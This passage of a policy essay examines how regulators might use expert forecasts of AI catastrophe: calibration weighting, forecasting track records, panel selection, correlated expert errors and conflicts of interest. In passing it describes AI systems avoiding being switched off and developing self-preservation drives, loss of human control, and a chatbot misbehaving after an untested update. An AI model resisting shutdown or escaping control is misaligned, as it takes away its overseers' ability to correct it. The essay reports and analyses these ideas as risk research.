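Most experts do badly on such tests. In 49 studies from 2006 to 2019, Cooke found that only 140 of 530 experts had calibration scores above 5%, the usual threshold in statistics. AI Impacts and the Forecasting Research Institute report medians that count every respondent equally, and nobody knows how many of those respondents would pass.

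Regulators treat the method as optional. The European Food Safety Authority's guidance offers it alongside two others. Cooke's list of studies names the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US Geological Survey and Canada's public health agency, and includes a study of tectonic hazards for siting radioactive waste in Japan. But the Yucca Mountain analysts gave their volcanologists equal weight, and EPA's consultants didn't combine their experts' answers about fine particles.

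Critics also doubt that the weights work as well as they seem to. *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) describes a comparison in which Cooke's weights beat equal weights in 44 of 45 cases. But Cooke and his co-author judged the results by the model's own formula, using the same seed questions that had set the weights. A fairer test uses some of the seed questions to set the weights and the rest to judge them, and Cooke has since published such tests.

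Researchers also disagree about how many seed questions are enough. *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF* (2020) cites decision analyst Robert Clemen's suggestion that the model probably needs more than ten. Of the 49 studies on Cooke's list, 26 used ten or fewer, partly because every extra question takes more of the experts' time.

More questions don't help much if they are all alike. Cooke's formula assumes that the seed questions are independent. *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model* (Calleo, 2026) shows that when they aren't, the formula can give well-calibrated experts low scores. Suppose analysts ask about the same economic indicator in several regions, and an unusual year pushes it up everywhere. A well-calibrated expert will miss all the answers and look incompetent. In the paper's simulations,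 the standard score failed up to 68% of well-calibrated experts on a test that should have failed 5%.

Correlation between seed questions would be a serious problem for AI. Benchmark scores, computing power and company revenue all depend on how fast the technology advances, so one surprise about the pace of progress could make all of an expert's answers inaccurate. Calleo calculates that if every pair of seed questions has a correlation of at least 0.25, any number of them is equivalent to at most about 15 independent ones.

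### Forecasts of AI progress

By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions in the 2022 tournament had known outcomes. Four of these questions were about AI benchmarks, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities each group had assigned to the actual outcomes.

| Result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
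| Score on MMLU (multiple-choice questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

An event with a 10% chance should happen one time in ten, so no single row proves that a group was badly calibrated. If the four results were independent, the superforecasters' numbers would put the chance of all four happening at about 1 in 32,000. But the results all depend on the pace of AI progress, and if they were as closely linked as those numbers allow, the chance would be 2.3%. The superforecasters clearly expected slower progress than occurred, but the four results are closer to evidence of one large mistake than of four separate ones.

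Both groups of forecasters were too optimistic about green energy, so they didn't underestimate progress in every technology. The median superforecaster expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 per kilogram in 2024 and the median expert expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50.

Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate, and both did far better than educated members of the public. But the typical individual didn't beat either of two simple rules, one that assumes no change and one that extends the current trend. These rules did well partly because many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, but the median still didn't beat the rule that extends the trend.

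The institute also checked whether forecasters' short-run accuracy was related to their estimates of risk by 2100, and the correlations were all close to zero. In 2024, Narayanan and Kapoor had written that if either group's risk estimates deserved trust, it was the superforecasters', because earlier research found that trained forecasters beat specialists. The results on the 38 questions don't support preferring either group's estimates.

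More recent results also show that most people expected slower progress. Todd (2026) scored 18 months of AI forecasts in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, including Todd's own forecasts as a member of the Forecasting Research Institute's standing panel. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, and AI experts did somewhat better. Company leaders expected slightly faster progress than occurred.

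| Forecast | Whose | Expected | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) at the end of 2026 | Todd | 32% | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro (competitive programming) at the end of 2026 | Todd | 23% | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of software task AI completes 80% of the time, end of 2026 | Most forecasters | 3 hours | Reached in April 2026 |
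| Combined annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic at the end of 2026 | Superforecasters | $90 billion | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help at the end of 2025 | Most forecasters | 4% | 5.7% |

Todd's two numbers in the table were already higher than most people's. AI Impacts has posted results from its 2024 survey. In one that Todd cites, the median researcher expected AI to solve a mathematical problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems in about 2054. OpenAI published an AI-generated solution to one of those problems in September 2026, some 28 years earlier. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that in summer 2026, leading human and AI forecasters still gave AI only a 5% chance of solving one that year. It adds that forecasting techniques that work in other fields seem to fail for AI, though some forecasting experts don't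 agree that there is a problem.

A few forecasts predicted faster progress than occurred. *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025, described AI reaching superintelligence within three years. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), who co-wrote the scenario, found that progress on the things they measured was about 65% as fast as predicted, and later revised this to about 75%. For example, they had expected AI to score 85% on a test of real software repairs by mid-2025, but the best score was 74.5%.

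Scoring forecasts before their deadlines also makes even perfect forecasts look too low. Lehmann (2025) explains in *Surprisingly-early bias in forecasts for unscheduled events* that an event that happens early is counted immediately, while one that hasn't happened yet stays open and uncounted. On the forecasting site Metaculus, only 35 of 2,018 resolved events had deadlines still to come, but including them raised the rate at which events happened, relative to the forecasts, by about 1.5 percentage points.

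The tournament's Olympiad question is an example, because it would still be open if AI hadn't won gold. Without it, the superforecasters' average rises only to 12.2% and the experts' to 30%. Todd's table has the same weakness, since it was compiled in October and most of the deadlines were at the end of 2026. Todd's prediction that leading AI companies would have $225 billion in revenue by then might turn out too high, but nobody could count it as a mistake yet. This makes it harder to say how often forecasters underestimated the pace of progress, but it doesn't explain a score of 94% where Todd expected 32%.

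### The forecaster who never goes below 1%

A track record on ordinary questions may not show whether someone exaggerates tiny risks. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters, F and G, who know the true probability of every event. F always reports it. G does too, except that G reports 1% for anything less likely than that, even a one-in-a-million event. How many forecasts would each have to make for F to have a 95% chance of the better score?

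The answer depends on the scoring rule. A log score is the natural logarithm of the probability a forecaster gave to what happened. A forecaster who gives 1% to an event that happens scores −4.6, and one who gives it 0% scores minus infinity. A Brier score is the square of the difference between the forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't.

G's minimum forecast, ε, is 0.01 here. Narayanan and Kapoor assume that the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so G's forecasts are wrong for only a fraction ε of events. For those events, G's average score is worse by on the order of ε under the log rule and ε² under the Brier rule. Averaged over all events, the gaps shrink to about ε² (one in ten thousand) and ε³ (one in a million).

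Luck affects the scores far more than that. Narayanan and Kapoor put the variance of a single score at about 0.1, so the average of N scores has a standard deviation of √(0.1/N). F's advantage can be detected only when this standard deviation is much smaller than the gap, which requires N to be on the order of 1/ε⁴ for log scores and 1/ε⁶ for Brier scores. If ε is 0.01, that means roughly 100 million forecasts for log scores and a trillion for Brier scores.

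These numbers depend heavily on a detail of the set-up, which is that F and G forecast different events. If they forecast the same events, they get identical scores 99% of the time and most of the luck cancels out. Choosing only rare events also helps, because G's minimum then matters every time. Suppose every event has a true probability below 1%, spread evenly, and both forecast all of them. F's average advantage under the log rule is ε/4, or 0.0025 per event, and the difference between their scores has a standard deviation of about 0.05. For 95% confidence, the average has to be 1.645 standard deviations above zero, so they need about

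(1.645 × 0.05 / 0.0025)² ≈ 1,100 events

| Events | F and G forecast | Log scoring | Brier scoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday | Different events | 100 million | 1 trillion |
| Everyday | The same events | About 100,000 | About 100,000 |
| All below 1% | Different events | About 100,000 | About 20 million |
| All below 1% | The same events | About 1,000 | About 1,000 |

(The first row gives Narayanan and Kapoor's rough figures, which leave out constant factors. With those included, they would be about 2 billion and 2 trillion.)

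So G's habit barely shows in an ordinary track record, but a test designed to detect it would need only about a thousand events. That test would still be hard to build, because someone would have to find a thousand independent events that were all very unlikely, without knowing exactly how unlikely, and then wait for the outcomes. If G's minimum were 0.01% instead of 1%, the test would need about 100,000 events. An AI forecaster could easily make that many forecasts, but there may not be enough suitable events to score them on.

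Larger errors are much easier to catch. Suppose the tournament's experts gave each of 200 independent dangers a 3% chance and its superforecasters gave each 0.38%. We would expect about six of the dangers to come true if the experts were right, and fewer than one if the superforecasters were right. Many similar events make a dispute of that size easy to settle. But AI extinction is a single event, and the closest events on which forecasters could be tested would be floods, coups or plane crashes. Narayanan and Kapoor compare relying on a track record with such events to believing a brilliant election forecaster who says aliens will land within a year.

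They also argue that scoring rules push forecasters towards high numbers. Overestimating a rare event barely lowers a forecaster's score, while a forecaster who says 0% can never recover if the event happens. But they explain in a footnote to their essay that an unsure forecaster gets the best expected score by giving the mean of their range, not the top. If a forecaster thinks the true risk is equally likely to be 0.1% or 9.9%, the best answer is 5%. That is far above the lower figure, but it isn't an exaggeration, because it is also the right probability to act on.

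### What a track record can support

Narayanan and Kapoor accept that someone who has predicted AI milestones well will probably predict the next ones well, if the questions are clear. A regulator planning for 2028 could reasonably prefer a group's median forecast to one person's guess, compare that median with a simple extrapolation of past trends, and be wary of forecasts from people who have repeatedly expected AI to slow down.

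Past errors about AI's abilities don't show whether the published risk estimates are too high or too low. Superforecasters underestimated those abilities, and their 0.38% may be too low as a result, since their median rose when the tournament's organizers told them to assume that advanced AI would arrive by 2070. But the risk also depends on how AI systems behave and how well people respond, and a forecaster can underestimate AI's abilities and still be too pessimistic about these. Todd notes that most forecasters correctly expected AI to have little effect on economic output and employment so far, even though they had underestimated what it could do.

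More of the tournament's questions will have answers in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have said by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts gave it 9%. The 2030 answers will provide more evidence of who understands the pace of AI, and the institute plans to check again whether the more accurate forecasters hold different views on long-run risk.

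We will learn very little just from surviving until then. Hubinger put the chance of extinction within ten years at more than 10%. The superforecasters' 0.38% by 2100 comes to about 0.05% per decade if the risk is spread evenly. If someone now finds 10% and 0.05% equally plausible, surviving to 2036 should lower the chance they give the higher figure only from 50% to 47%.

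## Who counts as an expert, and can a panel be balanced and independent?

A regulator can't use track records to tell whose estimate of the probability of AI catastrophe is best, so it has to choose experts on other grounds. The most obvious is that they should be representative, but "representative" has two meanings.

### Mirroring a field or covering its views

A group can represent a field by mirroring it, so that a view held by 20% of AI researchers is held by about 20% of the group. It can also represent the field by including at least one capable defender of every credible view, however unpopular.

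Mirroring the field's views requires a large random sample. If 1,000 randomly chosen researchers all reply, the share of them who hold a view will usually be within about three percentage points of the share in the whole field. Ten people are far too few, because if 10% of the field holds a view, a random group of ten has a 35% chance (0.9¹⁰) of including nobody who holds it.

Covering the range takes far fewer people, because analysts choose them deliberately. EPA's task force cites an informal count of 38 elicitations, in which almost 90% used 11 or fewer experts and the largest used 24. Some specialists think five experts are usually enough, or even three. American panels also stay small because an agency generally has to submit a request to OMB before surveying more than nine outsiders.

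A regulator needs a representative sample when the question is what researchers think. If a company tells Congress that nobody who works in AI worries about extinction, a large survey can disprove the claim, and AI Impacts gives this as one of the main reasons for running its own. For a probability to use in a cost-benefit analysis or a court petition, including the full range of views matters more, because the regulator will have to show that it heard the best arguments on each side. But a panel of five skeptics and five worried experts doesn't show that the field is evenly split, and the panel's average depends on how many of each the analysts invited.

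EPA's task force mentions that a study could get both by surveying the wider field before or after the elicitation and comparing its answers with the panel's. The task force adds that the idea needs more research, but such surveys already exist for AI.

### Expertise beyond machine learning

Suppose terrorists steal an AI model and use it to design a virus. A computer security specialist can judge whether they could steal the model, and a machine-learning researcher can judge whether it could help them. A virologist can judge whether the virus would work, and an epidemiologist can judge how far it would spread. Someone who studies governments would have to estimate how quickly the authorities would respond. A superforecaster may know little about any of this, but might notice that the panel's answers imply several such attacks a year when there have been none.

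A paper at a machine-learning conference shows competence in one part of the first question. Its author may have spent a career improving image recognition without studying how an AI system could escape human control or how a pandemic ends.

Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, tested how much 111 AI specialists, mostly academics, knew about safety research. Of these, 63% had never heard of "instrumental convergence" or had heard only the name. The term refers to the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue some of the same sub-goals, such as avoiding being switched off. (The paper's abstract gives 21% as the share who had heard of it, but that is the share who knew it well or fairly well.) The safety researchers knew less than the others about some standard machine-learning methods.

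Field found that opinions clustered into two outlooks. Some participants see AI as a tool its owners can control, and tend to think catastrophic risks are overstated and a misbehaving system can simply be turned off. Others expect advanced AI to act as an agent and develop drives of its own, including self-preservation. But many participants didn't fit fully into either group. While 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, 43% agreed that such risks are generally overstated, so at least a fifth must have agreed with both.

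Participants who knew the safety literature were more worried. Only 15% of those familiar with "scalable oversight" (ways of supervising AI systems more capable than people) agreed that we can always turn AI off, compared with 41% of the rest. Field suggests that some skepticism comes more from unfamiliarity with the research than from disagreement with it.

The evidence for that is thin. People who already fear AI have more reason to read about its dangers, so the worry may come before the knowledge. The link is also weak, with a correlation of only −0.23 between familiarity with instrumental convergence and the view that the risks are overstated. Field also had participants read a short text, either one of three warnings about technology or, for comparison, an ordinary news article, and their opinions hardly changed. A few minutes' reading is a weak test, but if ignorance were the main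 cause, the warnings would probably have had some visible effect.

The sample is also small. About 10% of the 1,090 people Field emailed took part, and most of the safety researchers came from the fellowship that funded the study. The safety researchers' average scores, such as 1.57 and 4.71, are all multiples of one-seventh after rounding, so that group probably had only seven people.

The survey is a good reason for regulators not to treat being an AI researcher as a qualification in itself. Knowing the vocabulary of AI safety isn't a qualification either, because people who accept the field's arguments wrote much of its literature. A panel needs both people who accept those arguments and people who understand but reject them.

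### How the group and the question change the answer

In February 2026, the organizers of the Summit on Existential Security, a meeting for leaders in existential-risk and AI safety work, asked attendees for the probability of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. The 59 who agreed to share their answers gave a median of 25% and a mean of 34%. Their answers ranged from 5% to 95%, and the lowest equaled the median in AI Impacts' survey.

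AI Impacts asked about disasters caused by AI, while the summit's question didn't specify a cause. One attendee was thinking largely of nuclear war after a collapse of civilization. Attendees also disagreed about what counts as disempowerment. One wouldn't count a future without today's humans if human preferences still shaped it.

Most of the gap probably comes from who attended. Someone who thinks the risk is negligible is unlikely to become a leader in reducing it, and the organizers acknowledge that their sample leans towards concern. Some attendees had also read one another's memos before they answered. The 25% is useful evidence of what this community believes, but it doesn't represent the views of AI researchers generally. A panel covering the range of credible views should include some members of this community.

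*What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026), a survey at University College London, gives a very different impression. It covers replies from 4,260 people who had posted AI papers on a preprint server. One question was "What one thing most worries you about AI?" The team sorted the 3,718 written answers into about 50 categories, assigning each answer to up to three.

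| Main worry | Share of answers |
|---|---|
| Malicious use | 10.6% |
| Misuse | 9.9% |
| Misinformation | 8.8% |
| Jobs | 7.1% |
| Alignment and control | 4.0% |
| Existential risk | 3.4% |

The paper's abstract rounds the last figure to 3%, but that figure depends partly on how the team defined the categories. Adding the answers about alignment and control, advanced AI, safety and disempowerment would bring the total to at most 12%.

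These percentages rank researchers' worries and are not probabilities. A researcher who thinks AI has a 5% chance of killing everyone may worry most about misinformation because it is happening already, while another who puts extinction at 0.1% may name it because it would be so terrible. The 3.4% is therefore compatible with AI Impacts' median of 5%, or with a much higher or lower one. Karanam, the team member who coded most of the answers, says in a summary titled *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that their value isn't in predicting anything. But the paper also advises policymakers to work on present concerns rather than speculate about future ones, and a ranking of worries can't support that advice without some estimate of how large each risk is.

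O'Donovan and colleagues object that AI Impacts' survey leaves no room for other ways of thinking about risk. This objection is only partly fair, because AI Impacts asked half its respondents about everyday dangers such as misinformation and inequality before mentioning extinction. AI Impacts in turn criticizes O'Donovan and colleagues' London survey for its 4% response rate. They report 7.6%, but that includes everyone who started the questionnaire. The replies they analysed came from 4.3% of the 99,516 people they invited, and they accept that these respondents probably aren't typical of the field. The answers also date from the summer of 2024.

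### When experts share the same errors

A large group of experts isn't much use if they all make the same mistake. In *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, Clemen and Winkler (1985) calculated how much less information a group provides when its members' errors are correlated.

Suppose that each expert's error has variance σ² and that any two experts' errors have a correlation of ρ, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). The average of n experts' estimates then has an error variance of

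σ² × (1 + (n − 1)ρ) / n

The average of m fully independent experts has an error variance of σ²/m. Setting the two equal shows how many independent experts the group is worth:

m = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

If the correlation between experts' errors is 0.3, ten experts count as 10 / (1 + 9 × 0.3), or 2.7, independent ones. At the same correlation, AI Impacts' 2,778 respondents would count as 3.3.

| Experts | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.01 | ρ = 0.1 | ρ = 0.3 | ρ = 0.6 |
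|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 9.2 | 5.3 | 2.7 | 1.6 |
| 59 | 59 | 37 | 8.7 | 3.2 | 1.6 |
| 2,778 | 2,778 | 97 | 10.0 | 3.3 | 1.7 |

A group with correlation ρ can never be worth more than 1/ρ independent experts, however large it grows. *A Generative Bayesian Model for Aggregating Experts' Probabilities* (2012) also derives this limit. Even a correlation of 0.01, too small to notice, would make 2,778 people equivalent to 97 independent experts.

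Nobody knows how strongly experts' errors about AI catastrophe are correlated, because measuring this requires knowing the true answers. *Why Are Experts Correlated?* (Broomell and Budescu, 2009) lists correlations between experts' forecasts in other fields. The average was 0.60 among thirteen *Time* magazine staff who forecast its advertising sales, and studies in medicine found 0.76 to 0.79. The correlation between the experts' errors may be lower, since good forecasters agree partly because they are right.

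Broomell and Budescu attribute agreement between experts mainly to shared evidence and also to similar ways of weighing it. AI researchers read many of the same papers and test the same models, and those who follow the debate know one another's p(doom). Hinton took other people's opinions into account in his published figure.

A panel can therefore gain more from a less accurate expert who makes different mistakes than from another leading expert who makes the usual ones. If choosing people from different fields lowered the correlation between their errors from 0.3 to 0.1, ten of them would be equivalent to 5.3 independent experts, more than all 2,778 machine-learning researchers at 0.3. This is a statistical reason to include the virologist and the security specialist, in addition to their knowledge of viruses and security.

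The formula assumes that all the experts are equally accurate and that every pair is equally correlated, so its results are rough. It applies only when the survey is used to estimate the risk. If the survey is used to measure what AI researchers believe, shared errors don't matter and each of the 2,778 answers counts in full, though the researchers who didn't reply may hold different views.

### Conflicts of interest

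EPA's task force would exclude anyone who has a financial conflict of interest or who appears to lack impartiality, even for non-financial reasons. The NRC asks for disclosure instead, and its commissioners wanted experts to declare both their biases and their conflicts at the start.

The European Union has rules written with AI in mind. The European Commission has recruited 60 independent experts to advise on the risks of general-purpose AI models and on enforcing the AI Act, according to its *AI Scientific Panel* page. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) bars them from working for an AI provider, or from having a contract with one if the contract could affect their independence. They must declare any other interests, their own or their close family's, that might compromise them, and the Commission publishes the declarations. An earlier draft of the regulation would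 have required experts to have no conflicts of interest at all, according to LexisNexis' *EU AI Act secondary legislation* (2025).

The table applies the three approaches to four kinds of expert. The entries are interpretations, since none of the documents discusses these exact cases.

| Expert | EPA task force | NRC | EU panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employee of an AI company | Excluded | Allowed if disclosed | Excluded |
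| University researcher with shares in an AI company | Excluded | Allowed if disclosed | Probably allowed if disclosed |
| Safety researcher paid by a charity worried about AI | Probably allowed | Allowed if disclosed | Allowed if disclosed |
| Academic known for doubting the risk | Allowed | Allowed if disclosed | Allowed |

The safety researcher is the hardest case. A grant from a charity doesn't give the researcher a stake in an AI company, but the next grant may depend on the charity still believing that AI is dangerous. EPA could see this as an appearance of partiality. But excluding everyone with such funding would remove many of the people who have studied the question most closely, so disclosure seems better. If the grant came from an AI company instead, the EU's ban on contracts might apply.

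Neither doubting the risk nor believing in it is a conflict of interest. EPA's task force wants experts from across the range of technically legitimate opinion, which would be impossible if publishing an opinion disqualified them. But a skeptic can have money at stake like anyone else. For example, LeCun, the best-known skeptic among AI researchers, founded an AI company.

Excluding people with conflicts can unbalance a panel. The six people's estimates range from Yudkowsky's 95% to LeCun's 0.01%. Excluding anyone who currently has a role at an AI company would remove Amodei, Hubinger and LeCun, and would raise the mean from 27% to about 42%, mostly because LeCun's estimate is the only very low one. If EPA's rule about appearances also ruled out Yudkowsky, who campaigns against building superintelligence, only Bengio and Hinton would be left. To keep a panel balanced, analysts who exclude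 someone need to find another expert with similar views and no conflict.

### Knowledge inside the companies

Excluding employees also deprives the panel of knowledge, because employees may have seen unreleased models, failed safety tests and incidents that never became public. O'Donovan and colleagues warn that as companies come to dominate AI research, their interest in secrecy could make it harder to hear from researchers at all.

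In the limited survey evidence, opinions about AI risk differ more by specialty than by employer. Field's survey measured agreement that catastrophic risks are overstated on a scale from 1 to 5. Industry participants averaged 3.57, academics 3.27 and safety researchers 1.57. In the London survey, similar shares of academic and industry researchers named existential risk as their main worry, although industry researchers were more likely to think that the public worries too much. A panel that excluded every company employee could therefore still be badly unbalanced if it had too many safety researchers, or none. But the questionnaires were anonymous and about AI in general, and employees may answer differently when a regulator is ruling on their employer's own product.

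The case for excluding AI companies' employees is strongest for those narrow decisions. An employee's financial interest could push an estimate for extinction by 2100 either way. But if the question is whether one company's new model is likely to enable a cyberattack within months, its staff would gain from a low number and its rivals' staff might gain from a high one. Inside knowledge is also most valuable for these decisions, though, because the people who built the model know the most about it.

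A regulator can get some of that knowledge by taking evidence from employees and leaving the probabilities to independent experts. The European Commission's rules let the EU panel hold public hearings with companies and other interested groups. Members can also seek confidential information from a company if the member leading the task has the support of at least a third of the panel. The AI Office then decides whether the request is justified, taking trade secrets into account.

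The arrangement has two weaknesses. Outsiders may not know which documents to ask for, whereas an employee on the panel could tell them if they had overlooked the most worrying test. Panel members also can't publish confidential information, so the public may see an expert's conclusion without the evidence for it. Keeping employees on the panel and disclosing their ties to their companies avoids the first problem but not the second, because most employees have promised their companies secrecy too.

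Disclosure seems better for broad questions about the future of AI, provided the analysts report the employees' answers separately so readers can see whether they differ from the others. For a decision about a particular company's model, employees of that company and its competitors should give evidence but not probabilities.

EPA's task force considers it unresolved whether the agency paying for an elicitation should choose the experts itself, which gives it control over quality, or have a third party choose them, which looks more objective. For controversial subjects, the task force suggests letting the public nominate candidates, as EPA's Science Advisory Board does. This would take longer, but AI companies and their critics could both nominate people before anyone knew what the panel would say.

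## Should AI risk estimates be held to these standards at all?

Critics and defenders of AI risk estimates both have reasons to reject the four conditions. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think no procedure can make a probability of human extinction credible if the experts have nothing solid to base it on. Defenders of forecasting think governments have to guess about AI anyway, and that writing down a rough number is better than leaving it unstated. Andrew Lohn thinks the problem is asking for a single percentage.

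### Why a government has to explain itself

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor start from the liberal democratic principle that the state shouldn't limit people's freedom because of a controversial belief that reasonable people can reject. Someone who publishes odds on a horse race doesn't have to explain them, since anyone can ignore them. But a government that bans open models because of a forecast has to explain the probability to the companies and researchers who must comply, and it can only get that explanation from the forecaster.

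A forecaster could persuade a skeptic by counting similar events. People have compared AI with animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and deadly accidents, but Narayanan and Kapoor reply that none of these helps predict whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it. A forecaster could also calculate from a theory, as physicists do with asteroids. Some researchers have estimated how much computing power human-level AI would need by assuming it needs about as much as the brain. That assumption is far shakier than anything in the asteroid calculation, and it has no bearing on loss of control. This leaves personal judgment, which Narayanan and Kapoor call "feelings dressed up as numbers". A good track record doesn't help much, because exaggerating tiny risks barely changes a forecaster's ordinary accuracy scores.

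Even so, Narayanan and Kapoor praise the 2022 tournament as the most elaborate and well-executed exercise of its kind and a good example of transparency. They think policymakers should ignore surveys that only collect researchers' numbers and publish the totals. The tournament and AI Impacts' survey get the same transparency score on the checklist, but only the tournament's organizers published the teams' reasons, and Narayanan and Kapoor care most about those. They read the reasons and concluded that the forecasters were speculating about superintelligent AI much as anyone else would.

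Their demand for evidence goes beyond the four conditions, because a panel could follow all of EPA's practices and have neither past cases nor a theory to work from. But regulators have sometimes applied a similar test before asking experts for their judgments, as when EPA's consultants dropped a question about fine particles for lack of research.

Other critics also put the burden of proof on those who warn of catastrophe. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), a philosophy paper, challenges the kind of argument that Carlsmith's model is built on. It cites the international summit that Rishi Sunak convened in 2023 and California's AI safety bill SB 1047 as examples of concern about AI, and holds that so much concern needs a correspondingly strong argument. *Why They Disagree* (2025) reconstructs Marc Andreessen's version, in which extraordinary claims require extraordinary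 proof. His unstated premise is that it is extraordinary to claim AI could destroy humanity. That premise needs its own argument, because 47% of the researchers who answered the general question in AI Impacts' survey gave extinction or similar disempowerment a chance of at least 10%.

### Guesses that nobody writes down

Katja Grace replies in AI Impacts' FAQ that there is no alternative to guessing, because a government deciding whether to rush or regulate a technology is already guessing how much good and harm will follow. Where no trustworthy model exists, Grace would rather rely on many fairly well-informed people than on the unacknowledged guesses of whoever decides. But Grace sees little reason to think the survey's forecasts are highly reliable, and says they are often a better reason for urgent, dedicated analysis than for acting on the exact numbers.

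Defenders of forecasting add that critics can check a stated probability. Suppose an official puts the chance of extinction from AI at one in a million. The same official sees a 1% chance of an AI-assisted cyberattack that shuts down the national power grid, and would raise the extinction estimate to one in 1,000 if that happened. These numbers contradict each other:

0.01 × 0.001 = 0.00001

The cyberattack scenario alone contributes a risk of one in 100,000, which is ten times the official's total. If the official had only called the risk "negligible", nobody could have found the mistake.

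Numbers also make it easier to see opinions change. On the forecasting site Metaculus, forecasters' combined probability that Russia would invade Ukrainian territory before 2023 rose from 34% in mid-December 2021 to 70% on February 11, 2022. The invasion came 13 days later. But those forecasters had a clear question, a short deadline and new evidence every day. If a panel's estimate of extinction by 2100 rose from 3% to 4%, it would be much harder to tell whether its members had learned anything.

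In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) recommend policies that depend less on forecasts. They favor resilience, the ability to withstand harm and recover from it, over "the false comfort of prediction". Better computer security, for example, makes a hospital safer whether or not its attackers use AI. This approach still requires some guessing. Money spent on hospital security can't also be spent on screening orders for synthetic DNA, so whoever divides the budget has to judge whether cyberattacks or biological attacks are the bigger danger.

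### Do low estimates need evidence too?

In a footnote to *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor explain why they discuss only the reasons forecasts might be too high. They say that people who want to restrict AI rely on high estimates and so have to defend them. If anyone proposed restrictions based on low estimates, they would want those estimates scrutinized in the same way.

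That is a reasonable rule about who has to justify a restriction, but it doesn't show that the risk is low. The same essay says that policies restricting AI development are unnecessary and likely to increase existential risk. A reader asked in the comments how anyone could be confident of that if the forecasts are so unreliable. The objection is strong, because claiming that restrictions would increase the risk requires comparing the probability of catastrophe with and without them.

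In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that restrictions concentrate AI in a few hands, which leaves society dependent on a single line of defense. But they also write that the consequences of AI policies are uncertain in direction as well as size. This makes it hard to be sure that restrictions would do more harm than good.

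Their optimism about AI systems with the wrong goals also depends on predicting how people will behave. They expect a system that badly misunderstands its instructions to fail at minor jobs long before anyone trusts it with important ones. The AI Futures Project, the group behind the *AI 2027* scenario, replies in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* that the least careful users will determine how fast AI is adopted. For example, the chatbot Grok called itself "MechaHitler" after an untested update, and millions of people went on using it once it was back online. The incident was far from a catastrophe, but it is evidence against assuming that companies will always test their systems before releasing them.

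Officials and experts also make confident claims that the risk is low. Narayanan, in *AI as Normal Technology*, slides for the World Bank, sums up the world's readiness for catastrophic AI risks as "We have work to do but we're on track." Constantin (2026), in *The AI extinction warning that split Silicon Valley*, reports that a Pentagon official dismissed Coxon's warning in September as a "doom loop". A regulator that relied on either judgment should ask for the same evidence and reasoning it would want from Hubinger for his 10%.

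A policy can also depend on a low estimate. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend that governments cautiously promote competition and open models, though they admit this could make a superintelligent AI harder to control. Taking that risk is sensible only if such an AI is unlikely, or if governments could change course in time. The policy passes their test because it takes away nobody's freedom, but the people it might endanger haven't agreed to the risk either.

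Under American law, agencies must explain why they remove restrictions as well as why they add them. In the 1983 case about airbags and automatic seatbelts, the Supreme Court demanded the agency's reasons for repealing a safety requirement. But agencies get more leeway when they decline to act in the first place, which gives opponents of new AI rules some advantage.

### Evidence for, evidence against and ignorance

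Instead of a single percentage, Lohn wants experts to report three shares: certainty of catastrophe (C), certainty of no catastrophe (N) and ignorance (I). Lohn calls C the Belief in a catastrophe. Its Plausibility is C + I, or everything that the evidence against it hasn't ruled out. The probability depends only on the evidence for and against:

p = C / (C + N)

For the die with three unseen faces, C is 1/6, N is 2/6 and I is 3/6. The Plausibility of a star is therefore 1/6 + 3/6, or 4/6, and its probability is 1/6 divided by 3/6, or 1/3. The table compares the die with four of Lohn's invented experts.

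| | C | N | I | Probability | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Die | 1/6 | 2/6 | 3/6 | 33% | 67% |
| Expert with a settled view | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0 | 25% | 25% |
| Expert who knows very little | 0.001 | 0.003 | 0.996 | 25% | 99.7% |
| Skeptic | 0.0005 | 0.4995 | 0.5 | 0.1% | 50% |
| Concerned expert | 0.0005 | 0.0015 | 0.998 | 25% | 99.85% |

The second and third rows both produce 25%, but new research would affect them very differently. The expert with a settled view has no ignorance left for research to reduce. If a slightly reassuring study led the other expert to move 0.01 from ignorance to N, that expert's probability would fall to 0.001 / 0.014, or about 7%.

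The skeptic and the concerned expert have equally strong evidence for a catastrophe, and their probabilities differ by a factor of 250 only because they disagree about how much evidence there is against it. In the argument about the burden of proof, a critic who shows that the case for AI catastrophe is weak has lowered C, but the weight moves to ignorance. To show that the risk is negligible, the critic also needs evidence for N.

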